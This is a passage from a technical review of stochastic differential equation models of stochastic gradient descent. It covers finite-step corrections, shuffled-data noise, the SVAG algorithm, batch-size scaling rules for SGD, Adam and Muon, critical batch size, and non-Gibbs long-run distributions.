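In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (May 2026), Igor Ignashin, Anna Radovskaya and colleagues argue that the standard Langevin equation misrepresents SGD at finite learning rates. They prefer to describe SGD as deterministic motion in a landscape that changes with every minibatch. Starting from the exact update with independent draws, they calculate how the probability density of the parameters changes in one step and expand the result in powers of η. For one parameter, with primes for derivatives, they find

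pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + η(L′pₖ)′ + (η²/2)[(C/B + L′²)pₖ]″ + terms of order η³

The Fokker–Planck equation for the order-1 Langevin equation is

∂p/∂t = (L′p)′ + (η/2)[(C/B)p]″

Multiplying its right-hand side by η gives almost the same expression, but without the term containing L′². Ignashin and colleagues conclude that the Langevin equation leaves out a term as large as its diffusion term.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the density also changes during the step. Over a time η, the Fokker–Planck equation changes p by η ∂p/∂t plus (η²/2) ∂²p/∂t² and smaller terms. If one works out the second derivative, the L′² term appears after all. What remains as the difference between SGD and the Langevin equation is

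(η²/2)(L″L′p)′

Adding (η/4)L′² to the potential has exactly this effect. The discrepancy of order η² per step is in the drift, and the order-2 equation of Li and colleagues already corrects it.

Ignashin and colleagues instead add L′² to the noise, so that D becomes η(C/B + L′²)/2. On a quadratic, this equation has exactly the same long-run variance as SGD, unlike the order-2 equation. But its long-run distribution has the wrong shape. For η = 0.5 and λ = B = C = 1, the density is proportional to (1 + θ²)⁻³, which has power-law tails. SGD with Gaussian noise of constant variance has a Gaussian long-run distribution, and SGD with conflicting targets never leaves the interval between them.

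Their most striking example is the random-curvature problem from the discussion of power-law tails. The slope at the minimum has variance d between minibatches, and the curvature h has mean λ and variance Γ. As mentioned there, the variance of θ under SGD stays finite only if

ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ)

The order-1 Langevin equation requires only ηΓ < 2λ for the variance to settle. With λ = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.2, ηΓ is 1.6, which is above the limit of 1.5 for SGD but below the limit of 2 for the equation. The variance under SGD grows by about 5% per step, since (1 − 0.5)² + 0.25 × 3.2 = 1.05, but the equation predicts that it settles at 1.25d. The order-2 equation also wrongly predicts that the variance settles, at 0.56d.

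The Langevin equation fails qualitatively here, although "diverges" applies only to the variance of θ. If h is Gaussian, as Ignashin and colleagues assume, a step typically multiplies a large θ by about 0.55 (the geometric mean of |1 − ηh|), so most runs remain near the minimum and the distribution of θ still settles. Its variance is infinite because of rare runs in which several large factors follow one another. The example also needs minibatches that vary so much that about 29% of them have negative curvature.

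### Measurements on a small language model

Ignashin and colleagues also measured the finite-step error on a NanoGPT model with 6.6 million parameters. They trained it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 32. After about 5,150 steps, the validation loss had stopped improving, at 6.63. They then took 100 steps of full gradient descent to get closer to a point with zero gradient.

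They started the runs described earlier from this point, 50 at each of three learning rates, and measured the spread of the runs along the 20 sharpest directions. They drew the minibatches with replacement and assumed that the variance of the minibatch gradient along each direction is γ times the curvature. They estimated γ from the spread at η = 0.001 and used the same value at the other learning rates.

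At η = 0.001, the Langevin equation and the discrete formula agreed to within 3%. At η = 0.01, the Langevin equation predicted a spread about 23% smaller than the measured one. The discrete formula had a median error below 10% at all three learning rates.

The curvatures along these directions were between 46.5 and 55.8, so ηλ was about 0.5 at the highest learning rate. With constant noise, the quadratic example predicts an underestimate by a fraction ηλ/2, or 23% to 28%. The experiment shows that the simple finite-step correction works in a network with millions of parameters, at least along its sharpest directions.

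The experiment can hardly show how the spread depends on curvature, because the 20 curvatures differ by only a fifth. It also tests the absolute size of the spread less well than it tests how the spread changes with the learning rate, because a separate estimate of γ from the gradient noise was 19% lower than the fitted one, an error nearly as large as the effect under study. The runs used learning rates at most a fifth of the 0.05 that trained the model. At 0.05, ηλ would be between 2.3 and 2.8, above the stability limit of 2, so neither the Langevin equation nor the discrete formula would have a steady spread.

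Ignashin and colleagues computed the full Hessian for two much smaller models, a digit classifier with 386 parameters and a tiny language model. The variance levelled off in sharp directions but kept growing in nearly flat ones. They present this as a departure from the usual picture of SGD settling into a stationary distribution, but it is consistent with Brownian motion. Along a flat direction, the order-1 equation becomes pure Brownian motion with variance η²kC/B after k steps, the same growth that their formula gives.

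The noise in the Langevin equation also scales correctly with η. The coefficient of dW is proportional to √η, and the Brownian increment over one step contributes another √η, so the noise per step is proportional to η, as in SGD. Ignashin and colleagues object that Langevin models use noise proportional to √η, but that is only the coefficient of dW.

Ignashin and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not contradict the Langevin equation in the limit of infinitesimal steps, and Li and colleagues never claimed that the equation is accurate at a fixed learning rate. The two works are therefore compatible, and the title *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* overstates the disagreement. The order-1 equation describes SGD well where ηλ is small and minibatches have similar curvatures, and it can fail badly elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks train under those conditions.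 Some experiments use an algorithm called SVAG to move gradually from SGD to the Langevin equation.

### A continuous equation for shuffled data

All of these theorems assume independent draws, but most training programs shuffle a dataset and go through it repeatedly. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that the future increments of ordinary Brownian motion are independent of the past, as if every future example were new. This is true only during the first epoch.

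Stefan Ankirchner and Stefan Perko proposed a different driving noise in an unpublished 2022 preprint, which Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, develops further. Consider first a program that shuffles the data once and then repeats the same order in every epoch. Let P be the length of an epoch in units of t, which is the learning rate times the number of steps. Draw an ordinary Brownian path W from time 0 to P, and repeat its increments in every later epoch:

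Ŵ(t) = W(t − jP) + jW(P) for t in epoch j, counting from j = 0

For example, if W is 0.3 halfway through the first epoch and 0.8 at its end, then Ŵ is 1.1 halfway through the second epoch and 1.6 at its end. Within an epoch, the increments look like those of Brownian motion, but the increments in the first epoch determine those in all later epochs.

With the population risk as L and a constant matrix σ such that σσᵀ = C/B, the equation for a constant learning rate is

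dθ = −∇L dt + √η σ dŴ

The usual Itô theory does not apply to noise whose future values are known, so Perko defines the integral separately for each path, as a limit of sums. This is possible because σ does not depend on θ.

For programs that reshuffle the data every epoch, the equation needs a more general noise, which Perko calls epoched Brownian motion. In each epoch, this noise is a straight line plus a Brownian bridge, a random path that begins and ends at zero. The line has the same slope in every epoch. The bridges are identical if the order of the data never changes, and independent if the program reshuffles at random. If the program reverses the order in every second epoch, each reversed epoch uses the previous epoch's bridge run backwards.

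The bridge contributes nothing over a full epoch if the learning rate is constant, just as shuffled gradient noise sums to zero when θ stays fixed. The line acts as a constant force. It represents the difference between the dataset and the population, and moves the point where the forces balance from the minimum of the population risk towards that of the training risk. In the earlier example of 100 targets, of which 55 were 1 and 45 were −1, this shift was 0.1. The equation gives a random shift with a standard deviation of 1/√100, also 0.1.

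Perko proves that the solution converges for a strongly convex, sufficiently smooth risk if the learning rate decreases in proportion to (1 + ct)^−β, where c is positive and β lies between 0 and 1. The limit is the point at which the slope of the population risk balances the constant force. In linear regression, this random point has the same mean and covariance as the least-squares solution for a random dataset. The result holds even for β up to 1/2, where the classical convergence condition fails because the squares of the learning rates add up to infinity.

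Perko connects the equation to real shuffling by showing that epoched Brownian motion is the limit of random walks that reuse the same increments in different orders. This makes epoched Brownian motion a natural model for large datasets, but Perko calls the approximation heuristic. Perko does not bound its distance from shuffled SGD, as Li and colleagues did for independent draws.

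## Tests on neural networks and the scaling of learning rate with batch size

The approximation theorems leave open whether the learning rates people use in practice are small enough for the Langevin equation to be accurate. Experiments can help answer this. The equation's best-known prediction, about changing the batch size, is one of the easiest to test.

### The linear scaling rule

The learning rate and the batch size enter the Langevin equation only through the diffusion matrix D = ηC/(2B), so multiplying both by k leaves the equation unchanged. An epoch consists of N/B steps, each lasting a time η, so its length ηN/B also stays the same. The equation thus predicts the same distribution of θ after the same number of epochs. This is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. The rule is useful because many processors can share the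 work on a large batch, so training with fewer, larger steps takes less time.

In the example with conflicting targets, the rule works well at first and then breaks down:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average θ after 8 examples, starting from 1 | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.430 | 0.0526 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.0833 |
| Langevin equation | η/B = 0.1 | 0.449 | 0.0500 |

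At a batch size of 20, the rule gives a learning rate of 2. This is the stability limit, where the variance grows without bound.

The rule also follows from adding up small steps, without any differential equation. If θ hardly moves over k successive steps with learning rate η and batch size B, the total change is −η times the sum of k minibatch gradients, all evaluated at nearly the same θ. That sum is k times the average gradient over all kB examples, so the total change is nearly the same as in one step with learning rate kη and batch size kB. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a similar argument to show that the noise in a single step need not be Gaussian. They require kη to be far below the stability limit 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature, so that the gradient stays nearly constant over the k steps.

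A successful test of the linear rule is only weak evidence for the Langevin equation, because the rule can hold exactly where the equation fails. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) gives an example in which the gradient of each training example is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 at every θ. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is aB for some positive constant a, where B is the batch size. After n examples, θ is −a times the sum of their gradients, whatever the batch size, so it is never positive. The Langevin equation gives a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which after five examples puts θ above zero with a probability of 1.3%.

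For some years there was also a square-root rule for SGD, which multiplies the learning rate by √k when the batch size is multiplied by k. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Alex Krizhevsky originally proposed it. The rule keeps the covariance of the noise in each step, η²C/B, constant. But an epoch then has k times fewer steps, so the covariance accumulated over the epoch falls by a factor of k. Under the linear rule, the noise in each step has k times the covariance, which makes up for the smaller number of steps.

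### Where the linear rule stops working

Smith and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the "noise dominated" regime, at small batch sizes, gradient noise limits the useful learning rate, and the linear rule should hold. In the "curvature dominated" regime, at large batch sizes, the best learning rate reaches the stability limit, which depends on the curvature and not on the batch size.

To find the boundary, they trained a Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. For plain SGD, the best rate was proportional to the batch size up to about 512 and constant beyond that. Test accuracy was constant up to about 512, then fell. When they removed batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations using statistics of the batch, accuracy began to fall at a batch size of only about 8.

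In a small recurrent language model, by contrast, the best learning rate grew as the square root of the batch size, then levelled off. Smith and colleagues suggest that this happened because successive minibatches came from neighbouring passages of text, so their gradients were not independent. Both derivations of the linear rule assume independent gradients.

### Replacing gradient noise with Gaussian noise

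The Langevin equation replaces SGD's noise with Gaussian noise and its discrete steps with continuous time. Li, Malladi and Arora test the first change separately by comparing SGD with "noisy gradient descent", which takes steps of the same length but uses the full gradient plus Gaussian noise of covariance C/B.

One can generate this noise without storing the enormous matrix C. Multiplying the deviation uᵢ of each example's gradient from the full gradient by an independent Gaussian number with variance 1, adding up the products and dividing by √(NB) gives noise with covariance C/B. But every step needs the gradients of all 50,000 training images, 400 times as many as SGD with a batch size of 125. Even these discrete runs took about a week per comparison on one graphics processor.

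| CIFAR-10 experiment | SGD | Gaussian noise | Full gradient, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, B = 125 | 89.4% | 89.3% | 75.5% |
| PreResNet32, B = 125 | 86.9% | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| VGG16, B = 125 | 86.8% | 86.5% | 80.9% |
| PreResNet32, B = 500 | 82.3% | 82.5% | not reported |

The figures are test accuracies. Within each experiment, all methods used the same learning rate, which started at 0.8 for B = 125 and at 3.2 for B = 500.

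Gaussian noise with the right covariance was thus enough to reproduce the accuracy of SGD, at least for these image classifiers. Any heavier tails in the real noise made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy dropped a lot without noise, but full-batch descent might do better if its learning rate were tuned separately.

### How SVAG approaches the Langevin equation

Testing the continuous-time approximation is harder because an Euler–Maruyama simulation needs the full gradient and correctly distributed noise at every step, and its steps must be much shorter than those of SGD. Li, Malladi and Arora instead use an algorithm called Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG), which needs only minibatch gradients.

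Choose a whole number l. At each step, draw two independent minibatches with gradients ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ and combine them with the weights

a = (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and b = (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

The update is θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (η/l)(aĝ₁ + bĝ₂).

The weights add up to 1, so the combined gradient still has mean ∇L. Because the minibatches are independent, its covariance is (a² + b²)C/B. The squares add up to

a² + b² = (1 + (2l − 1))/2 = l

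so the covariance is l times as large as before. For l = 1 the weights are 1 and 0, and SVAG is ordinary SGD. For l = 5 they are 2 and −1, and their squares add up to 5.

The step length is now η/l and the covariance is larger by a factor of l, so the diffusion matrix is (η/l)(lC)/(2B) = ηC/(2B), the same as for SGD. Increasing l therefore shortens the steps without changing the Langevin equation they approximate.

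The noise also becomes effectively Gaussian, because each short step contributes little to the total and many independent steps add up. The third moment of the combined noise, which measures its skewness, is a³ + b³ = (3l − 1)/2 times that of the original noise. Multiplying by (η/l)³ for the step length and by l for the number of steps in time η gives a total proportional to 1/l for large l. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that, under smoothness conditions similar to those in the earlier theorems, the error in the averages of test functions over a fixed time is at most a constant divided by l. The original SGD's learning rate can stay at its practical value.

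With conflicting targets and B = 1, the long-run variance of SVAG is η/(2 − η/l). At η = 0.1, it falls only from 0.0526 for SGD (l = 1) to 0.05 in the limit of large l. At η = 1, it falls from 1 at l = 1 to 0.667 at l = 2 and 0.533 at l = 8, approaching the Langevin value of 0.5. The Langevin equation describes SGD well if results hardly change as l increases, but not if they settle at a different value.

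SVAG takes l times as many steps as SGD and uses two minibatches per step, so it needs 2l times as much computation. This is practical only if the results converge at small l.

### SVAG on image classifiers

Li, Malladi and Arora trained PreResNet32 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs using SVAG with l = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.8, the validation accuracy curves converged quickly as l increased and closely followed SGD's. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, they converged to a different curve from SGD's.

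The linear rule scales the learning rate η in proportion to the batch size B, so the runs before and after scaling have the same ratio η/B. They therefore have the same Langevin equation, apart from the effects of batch normalisation, which makes an example's loss depend on the rest of its batch. SGD follows this equation before the scaling but not after it.

SVAG also followed SGD for VGG16 networks with and without normalisation, and under learning rates that rose and fell repeatedly or followed a cosine curve. It differed from SGD on CIFAR-100 with group normalisation, even at B = 128, and larger values of l improved accuracy there. Whether the equation holds therefore depends on the network and the data as well as on η and B.

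Most of these experiments shuffled the data every epoch, although the theorem assumes independent draws. In a separate comparison, sampling with replacement, without replacement and by shuffling gave similar test accuracy at l = 1, 4 and 16. Shuffling can reduce the spread between runs, as described earlier, without visibly affecting accuracy. Two algorithms can have the same accuracy but quite different distributions of θ, so these results support the Langevin equation more as a model of accuracy than of the parameters.

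### Comparing the gradient with its noise

Li, Malladi and Arora also derive a test for failure that does not require SVAG. It applies to scale-invariant networks, whose output stays the same if one multiplies all weights by a positive constant. Normalisation layers make many networks nearly scale-invariant. In a scale-invariant network, the gradient of the loss is always perpendicular to θ, because the loss is constant along the ray from the origin through θ.

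Suppose training also uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction ηρ at each step. By Pythagoras, an SGD step changes the squared length of θ to

(1 − ηρ)²|θ|² + η²|ĝ|²

The average of |ĝ|² is |∇L|² plus the total noise variance tr(C)/B. Let R, g² and s² be the long-run averages of |θ|², |∇L|² and tr(C)/B. If all three have settled, then

SGD: (2 − ηρ)ρR = η(g² + s²)

Langevin equation: 2ρR = ηs²

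In practice ηρ is tiny, so the main difference is g². Each SGD step moves in a straight line along a minibatch gradient, perpendicular to θ, and so lengthens θ. In continuous time, the drift turns continuously with the gradient and adds no length, so only the noise lengthens θ.

If R, g² and s² for SGD and for the equation agree to within a factor c, these relations imply g² ≤ (c² − 1)s². Li, Malladi and Arora use c = √2, so the squared gradient norm must not exceed the noise variance. Both the equation and this test depend on the noise only through its covariance, so the test detects only errors from finite steps. The order-2 equation contains the g² term that this equation lacks.

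A similar calculation gives a limit for the linear rule. With c = √2, the rule must fail if

k > 2(1 + s²/g²)

where s² and g² come from a single run with the smaller batch. For example, if the noise variance is 20 times the squared gradient norm at B = 32, the rule cannot hold for k above 42, or batches larger than 1,344. In experiments with several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the predicted limit was close to the batch size at which test error rose by more than a fifth above its lowest value.

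Passing the test does not prove that the equation holds. The choice of c is empirical, and Li, Malladi and Arora leave open which value guarantees similar test accuracy. The derivation also requires exact scale invariance and a long phase at constant learning rate in which the averages settle. Language model training usually ends long before the averages come close to settling.

### Shrinking the learning rate and batch size together

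Dividing both η and B by l keeps D constant, and this can be done until B reaches 1. But it does not necessarily bring SGD closer to the Langevin equation, because the noise may remain non-Gaussian.

Dividing the batch size by l makes the minibatch noise more irregular, multiplying its third moment by l². If the learning rate is also divided by l, each step contributes (η/l)³l² = η³/l times the original third moment, so l steps contribute η³ times it, the same as one step of the original SGD. With SVAG, the total over l steps shrinks as 1/l.

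In the Poisson example, the total count over a given number of examples has the same distribution however they are divided into batches. Even if batches could be smaller than one example, the limit would be a process with jumps. Li, Malladi and Arora show that the limit is generally an equation driven by a Lévy process, which has independent increments but may jump. This equation is the Langevin equation only if the noise is Gaussian from the start.

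### The effective learning rate with momentum

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients and multiplies it by a factor m, often 0.9, at each step. A gradient first moves θ by η times its size, then by ηm, ηm² and so on. Its total effect is

η(1 + m + m² + …) = η/(1 − m)

This is the effective learning rate. For m = 0.9 it is ten times η. If it is small compared with the stability limit, one can replace η with η/(1 − m) in D and in the linear rule. (Some programs multiply each new gradient by 1 − m, in which case η already is the effective learning rate.)

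In experiments by Smith and colleagues with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best effective learning rates were as follows:

| Batch size | Plain SGD | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 (77.0% accuracy) | 1 (77.0%) |
| 1,024 | 4 (76.7%) | 4 (76.8%) |
| 4,096 | 8 (76.1%) | 16 (76.8%) |

Each figure comes from a single run. Momentum makes no difference for small batches, but it extends the linear rule to larger ones. On a quadratic, the effective learning rate with m = 0.9 can reach 19 times the stability limit of plain SGD, because successive gradients in a sharp direction have opposite signs and partly cancel in the running sum.

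### Adam and the square-root rule

Most language models are trained with Adam or a related algorithm. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, with coefficients β₁ and β₂. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so step sizes are similar for parameters with large and small gradients.

It also changes how the learning rate should depend on the batch size. Suppose that a parameter's gradient noise has variance σ²/B and that this is much larger than the squared mean gradient. Adam then divides by about σ/√B, so its step is roughly

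−(η√B/σ)ĝ

This is an SGD step with learning rate η√B/σ. Under the linear rule, that learning rate must grow in proportion to B. It already contains a factor of √B, so η only has to grow as √B.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives SDEs for Adam and its predecessor RMSprop, and uses them to obtain a more complete scaling rule. When the batch size is multiplied by k, the rule multiplies η by √k and both 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by k, and divides ε, a small constant in the denominator, by √k. The changes to β₁ and β₂ keep the running averages covering the same number of examples as before. They also limit how large k can be in practice. With the common choice β₁ = 0.9, the rule gives a new β₁ of zero at k = 10 and a negative value for larger k.

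In the SDEs for Adam, one step corresponds to a time η² instead of η. Malladi and colleagues prove that these SDEs are a first-order weak approximation of Adam when noise dominates the gradient. They also show that no such SDE exists if the gradient dominates.

On CIFAR-10, their rule kept test accuracy within 3 percentage points between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192. In larger experiments, which included RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT model, results with small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in accuracy for images and 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for text. They also adapted SVAG to Adam. This version takes l² steps for each step of Adam, and its results stayed close to those of ordinary Adam for l up to 8.

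*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the 2022 equations are accurate mainly near minima, so the scaling rule may not hold throughout training. Its analysis of SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, explains why. Far from a minimum, the gradient exceeds the noise, and SignSGD moves at a constant speed that does not depend on the noise. The speed becomes proportional to the gradient divided by the noise, as the square-root rule assumes, only when the noise dominates.

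For a parameter with mean gradient h and Gaussian noise of variance σ²/B, the average sign is erf(h√B/(σ√2)), where the error function erf rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With h = 0.1 and σ = 1, the average sign doubles from 0.08 to 0.16 when the batch size grows from one to four, which leads to the square-root rule. At a batch size of 1,600 the average sign is practically 1, so the learning rate must then grow linearly with batch size to cover the same distance per example, as long as the steps remain stable.

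### Critical batch size

Above a threshold called the critical batch size, increasing the batch size noticeably worsens the loss achievable with a fixed amount of data. A simple calculation in the spirit of McCandlish and colleagues' 2018 work, which *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* reviews, explains why this threshold exists.

Consider one SGD step on a quadratic risk with the same curvature λ in every direction. It reduces the risk on average by

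η|∇L|² − (η²λ/2)(|∇L|² + tr(C)/B)

Define the noise scale as B_noise = tr(C)/|∇L|², the batch size at which the noise variance equals the squared gradient norm. The best learning rate is then

η = (1/λ)/(1 + B_noise/B)

The best learning rate is proportional to B when B is far below B_noise, as in the linear rule, and levels off at 1/λ when B is far above it. The reduction in risk per step depends on B in the same way, so doubling the batch size from a tenth of B_noise increases the reduction by 83%, but doubling it from ten times B_noise increases it by only 5%. The test by Li, Malladi and Arora involves the same ratio, tr(C)/|∇L|². When noise dominates at the smaller batch size, their limit for the linear rule is about twice this ratio, measured in the long run.

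The gradient usually shrinks relative to its noise during training, so the critical batch size tends to grow. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) uses this in training language models. It starts with a small batch, and whenever the critical batch size exceeds twice the current batch size, it doubles the batch size and multiplies the learning rate by √2.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chooses batch sizes with a formula that another group fitted to experiments. The formula gives a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a training run of D tokens, which is about 0.4 million tokens for a run of 1 billion and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. To be safe, the paper reduces the result by 20% and rounds down to a power of two.

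Definitions of the critical batch size vary, which makes reported values hard to compare. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) defines it as the largest batch size whose final loss is within 0.3% of the best. The paper scales the learning rate by the square-root rule during the search, so a failure of the rule would also lower the measured critical batch size.

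### Scaling rules in recent language models

Below the critical batch size, the square-root rule is fairly accurate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens and searched for the best learning rate at four batch sizes between 256,000 and 2 million tokens. The best learning rate grew as B^0.56, so an eightfold increase in batch size raises it by a factor of 3.2, compared with 2.8 under the square-root rule and 8 under the linear rule. The lowest loss differed by at most 0.004 across the four batch sizes.

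The rules are less reliable when the batch size is larger relative to the length of training. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* describes a revised law for Adam in which the best learning rate falls once the batch size exceeds the noise scale. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) ran the most extensive test in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They studied Muon, an optimiser that gives the updates of each weight matrix roughly equal strength in all directions, and used AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, for the remaining parameters.

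They tuned a language model at a batch size of 128,000 tokens and then tried 216 rules for transferring the settings to larger batches, training on about 1.7 billion tokens each time. They also tried 648 rules on CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, using each image only once in training. Two of the rules came from theory, one from an SDE for Muon and the other from minimising a bound on Muon's convergence.

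| Rule for a batch k times as large | Learning rate | Averaging coefficients | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule for SGD | × k | none | unchanged |
| Malladi and colleagues, for Adam | × √k | 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ × k | not specified |
| Dang and colleagues, from an SDE for Muon | × k | momentum coefficient to the power k | unchanged |
| Dang and colleagues, from a convergence bound for Muon | × √k | unchanged | unchanged |
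| Best overall in their language-model tests | unchanged | only β₂ changes, to the power k | × k for weight matrices |
| Best overall in their image tests | × √k | unchanged | unchanged |

No rule was best in both settings. In the language-model tests, square-root scaling did best at batch sizes of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but an unchanged learning rate did best at 1 million and 2 million. At those two larger sizes, both theoretical rules gave a higher loss than leaving all settings unchanged. The fitted formula above gives a critical batch size of about 0.5 million for 1.7 billion tokens, close to where the square-root rule stopped working, although that formula comes from different experiments.

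Dang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to differences between directions in parameter space. In a quadratic model trained using SignSGD with momentum, the best learning rate grows roughly as √B in directions where noise dominates and closer to linearly in B where the curvature is large compared with the noise. A network has both kinds of direction but usually uses one learning rate for a whole group of parameters, so no single exponent fits every direction.

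Dang and colleagues tested this idea by increasing the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through training and multiplying the learning rate by 4, as the square-root rule prescribes. This raised the loss compared with a run that kept the small batch. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. For switches during most of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss, while keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed it by at most 3%. The benefit disappeared for switches near the end, after the learning rate had decayed. The experiment confirms that sharp directions cause much of the extra loss, but not that the ratio of curvature to noise is the reason, because they selected the directions by curvature alone and did not measure the noise along them.

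## The long-run distribution and when it is a Gibbs distribution

If the learning rate stays constant, θ keeps moving for as long as training runs, so we describe where it is after many steps by a probability distribution. For the pollen grain, this is the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−U/T). The derivation of this formula assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points. Under that assumption, the risk and a single temperature would determine how likely each set of parameters is in SGD. Real networks do not have such noise, so to find the long-run distribution of SGD we need the Fokker–Planck equation for a general diffusion matrix.

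### The condition for zero current

For a diffusion matrix D(θ), the equation is

∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with J = −p∇L − ∇·(Dp)

The i-th component of ∇·(Dp) is Σⱼ ∂(Dᵢⱼp)/∂θⱼ. By the product rule, ∇·(Dp) = D∇p + p∇·D. Setting J to zero and dividing by p gives

∇ ln p = −D⁻¹(∇L + ∇·D)

The left side is the gradient of a function, so the right side must be one too. The current can therefore vanish everywhere only if

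D⁻¹(∇L + ∇·D) = ∇Ψ

for some function Ψ, in which case p is proportional to exp(−Ψ). A smooth vector field F is a gradient if ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair of parameters. For a million parameters that makes about 500 billion equations, which an arbitrary D(θ) will not satisfy. If they fail, probability keeps flowing in the long run even if its density no longer changes. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state.

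If D = TI, the field is ∇L/T and p is the Gibbs distribution. Some recent arguments depend on this case. For example, Huang and Deng's 2026 rule that momentum multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m) requires SGD to have a single temperature. When the noise is unequal, momentum multiplies the whole matrix D by this factor, and no single temperature describes the result.

Zero current alone does not imply a Gibbs distribution, because Ψ may differ from L/T. This already happens with one parameter.

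### One parameter with varying noise

In one dimension every continuous function is the derivative of another, so the condition always holds. If the risk keeps θ from escaping, the long-run density is

p(θ) ∝ (1/D) exp(−∫ L′/D dθ)

On a flat stretch, where L′ = 0, this reduces to p ∝ 1/D, so θ is twice as likely to be in a place with half the noise, because it leaves noisy places sooner.

The density peaks where L′ + D′ = 0, which is usually not the minimum of L. For example, if L = θ²/2 and D = 0.05(1 + (θ − 1)²), the noise is weakest at θ = 1 and the density peaks at θ = 0.091. The mean is still 0, because L′ is linear and the noise averages to zero, so the distribution has a longer tail on the negative side, where the noise is stronger.

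Noise that varies with position has a much larger effect on how probability is split between valleys. Suppose two valleys have the same shape and depth, with a barrier of height 1 between them, and D is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. A Gibbs distribution would give them equal probability. Under the formula, the density at the minimum where D is 0.1 is about 300 times the density at the other, because the ratio is 2 exp(1/0.1 − 1/0.2).

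If the noise vanishes at the minimum, the long-run distribution may have no density. In the earlier example with a shared solution, D = ηθ²/(8B), and the formula gives p ∝ |θ|^−(2 + 8B/η). The integral of this function near zero is infinite, so it cannot be a probability density. All the probability collects at θ = 0, which agrees with the earlier finding that SGD converges there.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find the same contrast in a simple kind of network. A deep linear network multiplies its input by K weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. The training data come from a fixed "teacher" matrix, whose singular values s measure how strongly it amplifies certain inputs. For each singular value, an amplitude w measures how much of it the network has learned, and w =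 s when learning is complete. If all layers contribute equally and the amplitudes do not mix, each w follows its own one-dimensional Langevin equation, with

D(w) = (ηK²/(2B)) (2(s − w)² + σ²) w^(4(K−1)/K)

where σ² is the variance of random errors in the labels. Without label errors, the noise fades as w approaches s, and all the probability collects there. With label errors, w has an approximately Gaussian distribution around s, with variance

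(ηK/(2B)) σ² s^(2(K−1)/K)

Corlouer and colleagues call this approximately a Boltzmann distribution. That description holds for each amplitude separately, but the amplitudes have different temperatures. In a two-layer network, an amplitude with s = 4 has four times the variance of one with s = 1. A Gibbs distribution over the weights at low temperature would give both the same variance, since each contributes (s − w)²/2 to the risk.

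In their simulations without label errors, SGD produced a distribution of the largest amplitude that was sharply concentrated at the teacher's value. Isotropic noise produced a much wider distribution. Gaussian noise with the position-dependent covariance produced one of intermediate width, which narrowed when the simulation used smaller time steps.

Diagonal linear networks, in which each layer only rescales individual coordinates, are simpler still. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Pesme and others that SGD noise biases these networks towards sparser solutions, which have more coefficients near zero. So when many solutions fit the data exactly, the noise can influence which one SGD reaches, even if no fluctuations remain at the end.

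### A quadratic valley with constant noise

With several parameters, the simplest case is a quadratic risk L = ½θᵀHθ with constant D. Let S be the covariance matrix of θ. The drift changes S at the rate −(HS + SH), and the noise adds 2D per unit of time. In the long run the two balance:

HS + SH = 2D

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, the solution is Sᵢⱼ = 2Dᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), and p is a Gaussian with this covariance. (For SGD with finite steps, the left side has an additional term −ηHSH, which generalises the earlier one-parameter formula.)

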